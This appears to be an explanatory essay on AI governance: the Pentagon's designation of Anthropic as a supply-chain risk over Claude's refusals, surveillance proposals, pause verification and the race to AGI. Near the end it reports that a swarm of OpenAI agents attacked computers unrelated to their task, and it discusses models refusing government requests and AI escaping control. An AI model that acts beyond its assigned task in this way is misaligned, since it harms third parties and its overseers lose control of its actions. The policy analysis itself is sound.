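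The two courts also gave different weight to Claude's past refusals. The appeal record described Claude refusing some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion piece that sides with the Pentagon. Lin discussed refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the majority relied on past refusals even though Anthropic later resolved them.

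Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the statute to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, not to cover an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

On 18 November, the government asked the full D.C. Circuit not to rehear Anthropic's case, according to Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by then.

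### The case for letting the government decide

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that no supplier would hold "any veto power" over his department. Trump wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief and the leaders he appoints. Their posts were full of insults, but their position has a serious democratic argument behind it. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or withhold money, but the public did not elect Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and cannot dismiss him. Letting one company forbid surveillance it considers dangerous could also let another forbid a military operation its owners dislike.

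Barak partly agrees, despite his fear of AI-assisted repression. He thinks democratic institutions, not AI laboratories, should decide how governments use AI and who oversees it.

A supplier's limits may also be impractical in military operations. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any further role in operations, but even a telephone call could take too long during an attack. Military planners also cannot easily rely on a supplier that may add conditions, and the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said at the May hearing that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*.

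The argument is weaker where the officials who give an order also decide whether it is lawful. Under "all lawful uses", an agency that wanted a list of critics would ask its own lawyers whether it could make one. The people on the list might never find out, so they would have little chance to sue, and a judge might never review the lawyers' reasoning. Congress could settle this with a clear rule, but it has not closed the gap in the law that lets agencies buy personal data.

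A supplier's refusal to sell is also weaker than a veto, since the Pentagon can buy from someone else. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the Washington court that the department could simply have stopped doing business with the company. Henderson worried about the government's power to go further. She wrote that a contractor must now agree to the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Fewer companies will refuse if they could also lose their other defence customers.

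The ease of changing suppliers makes Anthropic's refusal less threatening to the government, but also less useful to the public. If Claude refuses to compile a list of critics and another model compiles it, the refusal does not protect the people on the list. Axios reports that other model-makers did not refuse the "all lawful use" standard. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to provide AI to the Pentagon. In a leaked memorandum, Amodei called the "safety layer" in that agreement "safety theater".

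### What the dispute suggests about more capable AI

The two courts ruled on procurement, free speech and fair procedure, and neither had to decide whether AI should obey or refuse. But both sides relied on the fact that nobody can fully predict how a model will behave, a problem that would matter much more with AGI.

Amodei saw this unpredictability as a reason to keep Claude out of fully autonomous weapons, while Katsas saw it as a reason to respect the Pentagon's doubts about Claude. Katsas said at the May hearing that the department would still worry that "the model is unpredictable" even if Anthropic had no way to switch it off remotely. Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined his opinion, called the model a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government conceded in San Francisco that the same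 is true of every large language model, so unpredictability is a good reason to test every supplier's models but a poor reason to exclude only Anthropic.

A better argument for singling out Anthropic is that it might deliberately train future models to refuse. Katsas wrote that a "critical defense system" supported by Claude might therefore "fail to engage". Most people would want a missile defense system to obey, because a failure would be disastrous, but the same failure in a system meant to find the government's critics would protect them. A department that runs both kinds of system has a reason to demand reliable obedience from all its models, and after the September ruling, suppliers have a reason to provide it.

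That incentive may spread beyond Anthropic. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Endorses Broad Interpretation of Supply-Chain Risk* notes that the government could now use the statute against other domestic companies whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. The effect on these companies will depend on how much refusing would cost them. Anthropic told the court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, but it survived. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), it went public in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, and the Pentagon had used its models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. A small company with one large government customer might not survive such a fight.

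The day after the share sale, Michael complained on CNBC that Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its software for "battlefield management applications" or weapons development. These limits are broader than the two in Lin's account. If Michael was describing Anthropic's terms correctly, the government's fear of expanding restrictions looks more reasonable. But Lin treated it as undisputed that Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its restrictions.

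Warnings about advanced AI also gave the government's supporters an argument, because a company that calls its technology dangerous gives the state a reason to want control over it. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that in November a think tank aligned with Trump urged the court not to rehear the case and pointed to Anthropic's own statements about the threats that frontier models pose to the world. Others drew the opposite conclusion about national security. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the former CIA director Leon Panetta was among those who asked for a rehearing, in filings that argued in part that Anthropic's position strengthened America's lead in AI.

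The Clearinghouse's docket lists a joint brief supporting Anthropic from research groups and commentators, including the policy writer Dean Ball and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed another in their personal capacities, although their employers compete with Anthropic for government work.

Most of the refusing in this dispute was done by people rather than models. Amodei rejected the Pentagon's terms, and the engineers at rival companies who supported him could do so because their employers still needed them. If AI took over most of the work of building AI, a government would have far fewer people to persuade or intimidate. A model trained to refuse abusive orders might then be one of the last obstacles to them, but only as long as the people who controlled its training wanted it to be.

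## Can measures against AGI risk give governments too much power?

Governments could also gain power over AI through rules meant to prevent a catastrophe. A regulator that can block dangerous models might also block one that criticises the president. Officials could take software that finds people designing weapons and use it to find people planning a protest. The best-known argument for accepting some of this danger is about technology in general.

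### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put a ball back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass.

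His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot watch people closely enough to stop nearly every serious crime before it happens.
- No reliable institution makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
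- People and governments have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He uses "devastation" to mean something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade.

If mass destruction became easy, most remedies would fail. Punishment does not deter people who are willing to die, and if a dangerous discovery were kept secret, other scientists would make it again. Reducing the number of would-be attackers achieves little if a handful is enough. Bostrom thinks that halving their number might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%. The remaining option is to catch everyone who begins to prepare an attack. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings and passes anything suspicious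 to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, which is less than 1% of world GDP.

Bostrom regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He claims only that the hypothesis gives a reason for stronger policing and global governance, and that the reason is stronger the more probable the hypothesis is. He does not recommend building such a system, and he does not say whether the reason for it outweighs the dangers, which include despots who become safe from rebellion and a world government that never allows an alternative. For now, he suggests narrower steps, such as background checks in some biology laboratories.

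Bostrom argues that a state might have to build a surveillance system early and keep it on standby, because the system would take years to build and the warning before a disaster might last only days or hours. He admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government could simply switch the system on. He replies that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic.

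The economist Robin Hanson answered Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* in a post of the same name. He had yet to see data showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage, and he worried that "bad cases make bad law". The lack of such data is a reason to doubt that the danger is growing, although a technology capable of destroying civilization could appear without any earlier trend.

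Another objection is the harm to innocent people. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the penalty, or at least 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. He expects that after the loss of a few cities, the public would support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every plotter. That would put 800,000 innocent people in prison, and some would have a new reason to hate the state when they were released.

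The argument also fits AGI less well than it fits a bomb that anyone could build at home. Training a frontier model takes an enormous data centre, which few people own. Bostrom puts a race to superintelligence in a different category, where a leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe AI and losing to someone more reckless. He says it is unclear how domestic surveillance would help in such cases, and that surveillance might even worsen conflict between states. These cases need agreements between the few powerful actors involved. Watching every citizen would become relevant to AGI only if people could build AGI on ordinary computers.

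### Control and distribution

In his July 2026 essay published on Windows on Theory, Barak sorts responses to AI risk by whether they increase control or distribution. Control means restricting access to advanced models, research and open-source software. Distribution means spreading access widely and making governments and laboratories disclose how they use AI. A measure that lowers one risk can raise another, so he wants restrictions "narrowly tailored to address specific measurable risks".

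The best mixture depends on the danger. Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, because even a small hospital could have an AI agent that installs security updates and constantly monitors its network. If so, wide access to AI would make people safer. He is less sure about biological weapons, and sees models' refusals to answer dangerous questions as a way to gain time to improve vaccines, virus detection and screening of DNA orders.

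He also describes how control could backfire. A terrorist group uses AI in a serious but limited attack, and the US government panics and withholds all new models from the public, leaving the best systems to laboratories and security agencies. China starts a secret programme, each side fears the other, and eventually one believes it has a brief advantage and is tempted to strike first. The scenario is invented, and Barak's employer, OpenAI, earns its money from wide access. But secrecy does have a real drawback, because neither the public nor a rival can check what a closed programme is doing.

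The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, tries to combine control with distribution. Under "Plan A", its recommended course, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040 and audit each other's data centres in the meantime. The plan includes versions of all four measures discussed below, and critics have closely examined the powers it would create.

### Licences for frontier models

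A licensing system would require companies to get permission before training or releasing a frontier model. This would reduce the risk that a developer under competitive pressure releases a barely tested system. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require tests, plans or reports, but not a licence to begin training. Amodei's proposal to let officials block models that fail tests for four named dangers would go further than either law.

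The new power would belong to the executive or to an agency whose leaders it appoints. Officials could approve the models of friendly companies quickly, keep critics waiting, or attach political conditions. China's safety standard for chatbots already includes a test of political obedience. The threat of refusing a licence would also be powerful. The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic from defence work when the company refused its terms, but a government that controlled licences could stop such a company from releasing any model at all.

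Even an honest agency could concentrate power, because a large company can afford lawyers and lengthy tests more easily than a new competitor can. If this leaves fewer companies in the market, a government has fewer to put pressure on.

### Limits on open models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, change it and train away its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. Limits on open models therefore make it harder for terrorists to get a dangerous system, or for a secret project to use one as a starting point for something more capable.

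Under such limits, people would depend on the companies that run the models. A company can record every question and cut off a customer, and a government can order it to do either. Dissidents who run an open model on their own computers do not face this danger.

Commenters on *AI 2040 Is It Actually a Deal*, a critique of Plan A, disagreed about how much that matters. One pointed out that very few people run models at home, and that the US government could already in theory read conversations with models on large companies' servers. The critic compared open models to encryption. If only suspects used encryption, using it would mark a person as a suspect, so its ordinary users protect everyone else. Anyone who comes to fear the government can also start using it. Another commenter added that a government that must ask a company for particular records has less power than one with direct access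 to the hardware.

Open models can also help the police. In early 2024, according to *Isn't the real concern AI-enabled surveillance?*, Western companies controlled access to the most advanced models and could refuse authoritarian uses, but this might change as powerful models became easier to get. Chinese police bureaus have since announced that they use models from DeepSeek, whose R1 model is open. Limits on open models could therefore take a tool from a repressive state as well as from its critics. The state would probably lose less, since it can pay a company to build a replacement.

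Some people want to restrict ideas too. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter proposed that only researchers with a security clearance should have access to advanced AI knowledge, with severe penalties for spreading it. One of the plan's authors objected that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether an AI was safe. Another participant noted that the American and Chinese governments would then both know of any dangerous breakthrough and could each use it secretly.

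### Monitoring of users

AI companies can screen conversations for signs that someone is designing a weapon or building a more dangerous AI. Barak thinks this deters people better than a refusal does. A North Korean intelligence officer has little to lose by asking a model that might refuse, but he would hesitate if asking could expose his whole plan.

Monitoring conversations with AI lets companies, and any government that can compel them, see what people ask in private, including questions they might otherwise take to a doctor or lawyer. Barak proposes that only AI monitors see the conversations, with clear rules about what they may report, strict limits on how long companies keep the data, and no access for human staff. This would stop employees from browsing through customers' secrets, but a government could still abuse the system just by adding to the list of what the monitor reports.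 An AI told to report "unlawful assembly" could produce a list of protest organisers without any official reading a conversation.

Plan A does provide some privacy. Less capable models could run with "zero data retention", meaning the company keeps no record of the conversation. But the critique points out how little computing power the plan allows for this. The caps below are in H100-equivalents, each equal in power to one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. The shares assume all three caps are reached.

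| Privacy for the user | Worldwide cap | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention | 100,000 | 0.0001% |
| Zero data retention with some probability | 100 million | 0.1% |
| No zero data retention | 100 billion | 99.9% |

These shares understate how many conversations would be private, because factories and research would use far more computing power than someone asking for advice. Still, 100,000 chips for 8 billion people is only one chip for every 80,000 people. One of the plan's authors replied that it would "still work OK" with much more private use and without its ban on advanced open models. If so, Plan A may not need its most worrying parts. The critic also complained that the plan has an elaborate mechanism to stop either country from leaving the agreement but nothing comparable to make them respect privacy, which is harder to answer.

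### Verification of a pause

In a pause, states would agree to stop or limit the training of more capable AI and would verify each other's compliance. This lowers the risk that competition drives developers to build AGI before they can control it, provided that rivals join.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of Plan A, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) how verification would work. Only a few companies design or make advanced AI chips, so the two governments could order them to sell only to licensed customers. Officials would trace existing chips through sales records and move them to data centres open to inspectors from the other country. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a government that hid the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with them.

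Two governments would then control hardware on which much of the world's economy might depend. Under Plan A, each could also destroy the other's computing power, but would lose its own. The critic fears that a leader might threaten to do this in a dispute unrelated to AI safety. The plan also lacks a clear procedure for settling ordinary disagreements. In one episode, governments ban a training method because most of them consider it unsafe, with the more powerful countries' opinions counting for more. Other countries eventually join the system, but Alexander describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers".

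Barak worries instead that a pause might be hard to verify. Research that makes AI safer can look much like research that makes it more capable, and a developer might disguise training as ordinary use. More intrusive inspection would catch more cheating, but could also concentrate more power. A pause might also protect today's leading companies from competitors, much as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty favoured the countries that had already tested a bomb. He still wants governments to consider a verified pause.

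The danger to liberty would probably grow as a pause went on. Alexander expects chips and algorithms to keep improving until people can train dangerous AI on the hardware of a university department. Inspectors could no longer find it by looking for giant buildings, and he says stopping this progress entirely "could require authoritarian-seeming interventions". AGI would then be much more like Bostrom's easy bomb. This is one reason Plan A limits the delay to a decade or two and uses the time to work on alignment.

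### Emergency powers and the alternative

An essay in New Humanist warns that fear of superintelligence could "harden law into tyranny" if democracies respond with emergency powers. It reports that the share of Britons who ranked AI among the three likeliest causes of human extinction rose from 7% in 2022 to 17% in 2023. The investor Peter Thiel, who has money in AI companies, was among the first to warn that fear-driven regulation could do more harm than good. The essay treats the warning as serious despite his financial interest, and proposes that a democratic law on AI should be publicly debated, open to challenge, limited in scope and reversible.

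By that standard, the EU's AI Act does fairly well. Elected representatives voted for it and people can file complaints under it, but it has no clause requiring legislators to renew it periodically or let it expire. The British and American institutes that test advanced models do less well, because neither Parliament nor Congress created them, although their findings are only advisory for now. Speed is also a source of tension, because an agency that acts quickly leaves less time for debate. Days after the EU's governments approved the Act, Bengio, Hinton and others called in *Science* for expert, fast-moving agencies to supervise the most powerful systems.

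The laws adopted so far out of concern about advanced AI have been mild. The harshest threat against an AI company, Hegseth's suggestion that he might use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, came from an official who wanted fewer limits on military AI. A government that wants emergency powers may not need fear of AGI to justify them. But these cases are weak evidence of how a government would behave after an AI-caused disaster, when the public might accept much stronger measures.

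Defenders of strong rules answer that power would be concentrated without them too. The AI Futures Project argues that the companies with the best AI would gain enormous power by default, and that Plan A spreads this power among more companies and countries. One of the plan's authors adds that surveillance could be even worse under most alternatives.

One critic replied that every such plan has a close variant in which the people who carry it out keep the power for themselves, and that they would always have a reason to choose that variant. The author answered that a consortium of governments, some of them democratic, is "way less bad than a single global dictator". This answer is reasonable, but it depends on the democracies having real influence in the consortium.

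Séb Krier, who used to work for the British government, objected that under Plan A "a cadre of elites" would decide which research was permissible. In *Our Response to Seb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project says it first listed this claim as a false representation, then took it off the list because it was less clear-cut. The group also accepts that the plan gives governments a larger role, and that this is "a genuine downside" for anyone who expects them to perform badly. Where possible, it prefers cap-and-trade schemes, in which companies buy and sell a limited number of permits and officials make fewer individual decisions.

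A government can usually do more harm to its critics than a company with the same AI, because companies have no police or prisons. But if AI became capable enough to replace soldiers and officials, a company that controlled it might not remain weaker than the state for long.

### Designs meant to lower both risks

The simplest safeguard is to limit a power to named dangers. Bostrom's argument supports only the ability to stop acts that almost everyone condemns, and Amodei's blocking power would cover only the four dangers he names. A court could enforce such a limit if the law defined the dangers precisely, and an expiry date would force legislators to reconsider the law. SB 53 already limits its disclosure rules to named dangers, but the blocking power is still a proposal.

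Bostrom also suggests "structured transparency", in which a surveillance system works only if several independent bodies agree, and each official sees only the information they need. Suppose three bodies must approve every search, and each would approve an abusive one 10% of the time. If they decide independently, all three will approve only one in a thousand abusive searches (0.1³). But the requirement offers almost no protection if a president has filled all three bodies with loyal allies.

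The public could act as another check. In the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, the AI Futures Project proposes "total research transparency". Companies would still run their research data centres, but they would publish nearly all their code, methods and experiments, keeping only model weights and some training data secret. Anyone could buy computing time inside these centres and test the newest models, so officials would not have to rely on experts employed by the companies they regulate.

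Publishing so much would also help anyone trying to cheat. The AI Futures Project very roughly guesses that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under this scheme, compared with 14% if researchers had to stay inside a sealed site. Total transparency would also be an incomplete safeguard against secret loyalties, because people could not read most of the training data themselves and would need AI systems to search it. Citizens who knew exactly how a model was trained might still not know how the police were using it. No country today requires anything like this level of transparency.

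Monitoring large computing sites threatens privacy much less than monitoring people, as long as inspectors look only at the hardware. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes claims that states might want to confirm, from the size of a developer's computing resources to how people use a finished model. Inspectors can check computing resources by doing little more than counting chips, but checking how people use a model could expose private conversations.

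Privacy-preserving verification is meant to avoid that. In a simplified version, a company declares that certain chips are answering customers' questions and not training a new model. A device in the data centre records digital fingerprints of the data that pass between the chips. Inspectors pick a few moments at random. A computer that both countries have examined then repeats the work declared for those moments and compares the resulting fingerprints with the recorded ones. The inspectors learn only whether the fingerprints match, so nobody sees the conversations or the model.

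*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify compliance with rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would need special hardware in the data centres and a jointly verified site for the private calculations. In July 2026, Alexander thought the technology for Plan A would take another one to two years. He says some control over the chip supply already exists, but mutual inspection does not.

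IFP, an American think tank, recommends that government and industry form a consortium to build prototypes and a fully verifiable data centre. It also recommends that intelligence agencies develop their own ways to monitor other countries' computing power. Agencies could do that without anyone's consent and without the privacy protections of the cooperative tools. States that want to check on one another before those tools are ready will therefore probably rely on spying.

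## Does fear of authoritarian AI justify racing to build AGI first?

Governments have little reason to trust a shared pause on AGI development if they can detect cheating only by spying on one another. A democracy in that position may decide that it is safest to build AGI before an autocracy does. Fear of authoritarian misuse then becomes a reason to move faster, and speed is what most worries people who fear losing control of AGI.

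### The case for democratic leadership

In his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that superintelligence would give its first owner an overwhelming military advantage, and that a dictator who had it might never lose power. He wanted American laboratories to protect their secrets from Chinese spies, and expected the US government to eventually take over the most advanced work. He also thought a comfortable lead would make AI safer, because a country far ahead of its rivals could pause for a few months to fix a dangerous model without fear of being overtaken.

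Amodei makes a similar case in his June 2026 essay. He imagines a data centre of 100 million AI "geniuses", with 10 million each working on military strategy, drone production, weapons research, and so on. A country three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. He argues that if AI could also make repression permanent, it matters even more that the most powerful countries are democracies.

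Amodei therefore proposes a coalition of democracies. Its members would share advanced chips and the machines that make them, and deny both to adversaries. They would agree on compatible safety rules, defend one another against attacks that use AI, and share benefits such as faster approval of new drugs. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression and restrain their own governments. Each country would keep its sovereignty, and others could join once they met the standards. He hopes the whole world will eventually join.

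The condition about repression gives outsiders a reason to reform, but the coalition would struggle to enforce it against its strongest member. Amodei wants members to have safeguards like those he proposes for the United States, but the data-broker gap there is still open, so the coalition's natural leader might not qualify for membership.

Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, also wants the United States to build a lead over China and then use it to put safety first, according to GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, add that a longer lead would strengthen America's position in negotiations. The plan to use a lead for safety fails if the leader never slows down, and a government that believes it is months from military dominance will find it hard to stop.

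### Why winning the race might not help

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if any group builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, it will kill everyone. If they are right, it makes no difference whether a democracy or an autocracy builds it first. Most researchers are much less certain, but racing would still be unjustified if the risk it added outweighed the benefit of winning.

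Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the beliefs that make a race attractive also make it dangerous. If superintelligence brings total dominance, a country that is falling behind has a strong reason to attack before the leader finishes building it. A system that powerful would also be hard for its developers to control, and would give the winning government enormous power over its citizens.

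In *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) use the atomic bomb as a warning. The United States had a monopoly on the bomb for just four years, from 1945 to 1949, and the arms race that followed brought it closer to destruction than ever before. President Kennedy put the chance of disaster during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "1 in 3 to even". Supporters of racing can answer that the world survived, and that a Nazi or Soviet monopoly might have been worse.

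According to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, former Google head Eric Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that a state openly seeking a monopoly on superintelligence would provoke sabotage, including attacks on its data centres. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* bases a deterrence strategy on this expectation, called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which the United States would threaten to retaliate against any rival's destabilising project. The threat might discourage states from rushing to build superintelligence, but a mistaken belief about what a rival was building could start a conflict.

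Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accuses Amodei of contradicting himself. On Bauschard's reading, Amodei warns that AI may escape human control when he writes about safety, but seems to treat the same systems as obedient tools of the state when he writes about China. This is only partly fair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would also risk misalignment, and that they could dominate democracies militarily "even if they avoid those risks".

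### A model of reckless competition

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models the argument about racing mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will be safe if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner's AI is unsafe, everyone suffers a disaster.

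The model also includes "enmity", which measures how much a team minds losing to a rival whose AI is safe. At 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers the rival's victory as bad as the disaster. Fear of authoritarian AI is a form of enmity. When two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader ends up choosing:

Leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity (with a maximum of 1)

To see why, let winning safely be worth 1 and disaster 0, and suppose the leader chooses safety *s*. The rival can overtake by choosing a safety level just below *s* minus the lead, and that level is then its chance of winning safely. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is *s* × (1 − enmity). Staying behind is at least as good only if *s* × enmity is at most the lead. If the leader chose an *s* above that limit, the rival would do better by overtaking.

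With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 1, the leader's AI is safe only 40% of the time. That rises to 80% if enmity falls to 0.5, and drops to 20% if enmity stays at 1 but the lead shrinks to 0.2.

The model therefore supports both Aschenbrenner's claim that a longer lead allows more safety and his critics' claim that fear makes a race more reckless. The enmity in the formula is the rival's, because the rival decides whether to take risks to overtake the leader. If the United States leads, its safety depends partly on how much China fears an American victory.

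The model leaves out agreements between the teams and assumes that safety work always slows development. But some safety research also makes an AI system more useful, and a company may lose customers if its product misbehaves.

### A worked comparison

An invented example shows what a government has to weigh. If it races, there is a 20% chance of a misalignment catastrophe. If the world avoids that, there is a 10% chance that an autocracy leads in AI. If the government is cautious, the chances are 10% and 30%. Count the catastrophe as a loss of 1 and autocratic leadership as a loss of *v*. The expected losses are:

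Racing = 0.20 + (0.80 × 0.10)*v* = 0.20 + 0.08*v*

Caution = 0.10 + (0.90 × 0.30)*v* = 0.10 + 0.27*v*

Racing and caution are equally good when *v* is about 0.53. Caution is better if autocratic leadership is less than about half as bad as the catastrophe, and racing is better if it is worse than that.

The calculation so far assumes that the risk of catastrophe under caution is 10% whoever leads. But an autocracy that overtook a cautious democracy would probably have done so by racing, so suppose its AI carries the 20% risk. Caution then leads to catastrophe with probability 0.70 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.13, and to autocratic leadership without catastrophe with probability 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24. The expected loss under caution becomes 0.13 + 0.24*v*, and the threshold falls to about 0.44.

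The table shows how the threshold moves when one assumption in the original example changes.

| Changed assumption | Caution is better if *v* is below |
|---|---|
| None | 0.53 |
| An autocracy that leads carries a 20% risk of catastrophe | 0.44 |
| Caution reduces the risk of catastrophe only to 18% | 0.12 |
| Racing carries a 30% risk of catastrophe | 1.0 |
| Caution raises the chance of an autocratic lead only to 15% | 1.8 |
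| The autocracy slows down too, so the chance stays at 10% | 10 |

The assumptions that matter most are how much caution improves safety and how much it helps the autocracy. If extra time hardly reduces the risk of misalignment, racing is better even for people who fear autocratic leadership only moderately. If the autocracy would slow down too, caution is better for almost everyone.

The meaning of "leads" also matters, because a country can lead in AI without ruling the world. Suppose an autocratic lead had a one-in-five chance of turning into a lasting global tyranny as bad as the catastrophe, and otherwise did no harm. Then *v* would be 0.2, and caution would be better in every row except the third.

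Bauschard asks how a small advantage in AI models would become military domination. One country might have the best model while another has better robots or uses AI in more factories. Drones also require minerals, energy, engineers and supply chains. He thinks an advantage matters when it changes what one side can do to the other, for example if China could attack American infrastructure with AI and American systems could neither detect nor recover from the attack. Amodei could reply that an AI able to do the work of millions of experts would soon improve the factories and supply chains too.

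It is also uncertain how hard China is racing. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in written testimony that Chinese policymakers' goal is to use AI throughout the economy, in areas such as manufacturing and health care, and "not to achieve AGI". Chinese companies may be more ambitious than their government, and DeepSeek's founder has named AGI as his company's goal.

A government that starts a race out of fear of an autocracy may not stop when it learns that its rival is far behind. The United States built the atomic bomb largely because it feared that Germany would build one first. Late in 1944, Allied investigators found that the Germans were nowhere near a bomb, but the American project continued. The physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave it on grounds of conscience.

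### How much lead is there to spend?

In February 2026, Nonzero, a newsletter that questions the AI race, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic would not hold hands on a stage in India. According to the newsletter, they still agreed that America had to develop AI at "warp speed". By September, both were calling for the industry to slow down.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for his change of mind. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but he argues that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce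 the danger.

His plan has three steps. Companies would give independent evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian states. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels for this last step, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

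Amodei says that democracies can slow AI development only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects, Bauschard reports. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants to protect that lead through restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better security against theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another without permission.

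Even this limited slowdown met resistance. President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", and Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agreed. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) was more open to the idea but insisted that China show similar restraint. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, supported the aim but asked why the industry should police itself, especially when Amodei's company was winning. A plan meant to keep AI under control could also concentrate power over it if only a few companies set the pace.

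ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* tries to estimate how much time is available. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, measured by public release dates. The article adds roughly two months because American companies often withhold their best models for longer. Both figures are shorter than the lead of a year or two that Amodei wants.

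But an American slowdown might not shrink the lead by the same amount of time, because Chinese companies would have less to copy and might slow down too. They partly depend on American progress, which they can follow by distilling models, copying proven methods and buying older training data more cheaply. ChinaTalk cites an IFP estimate that top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which alone should put the American laboratories about 13 months ahead. Distillation cuts that lead by about half.

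Giving up computing power would also shorten the lead by less than one might expect. A 16-fold advantage, worth 13 months, is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months if all are worth the same. American laboratories that gave up half their computing power would therefore lose roughly three months of their seven-month lead, which is a large part of it but not all.

Another option is to wait longer before releasing models. If copying saves Chinese companies six months and American laboratories delay every release by six months, the gap between the best models may hardly change. But delaying release does little to prevent a laboratory from losing control of a model internally, since the company can keep improving the model and using it for research before releasing it.

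ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably slow down and keep its lead, even without an agreement. That brings the worked comparison closer to the row where caution raises the chance of an autocratic lead to only 15%. The estimates rest on little direct evidence, mostly experiments with DeepSeek's models, and a breakthrough that did not depend on American work would invalidate them.

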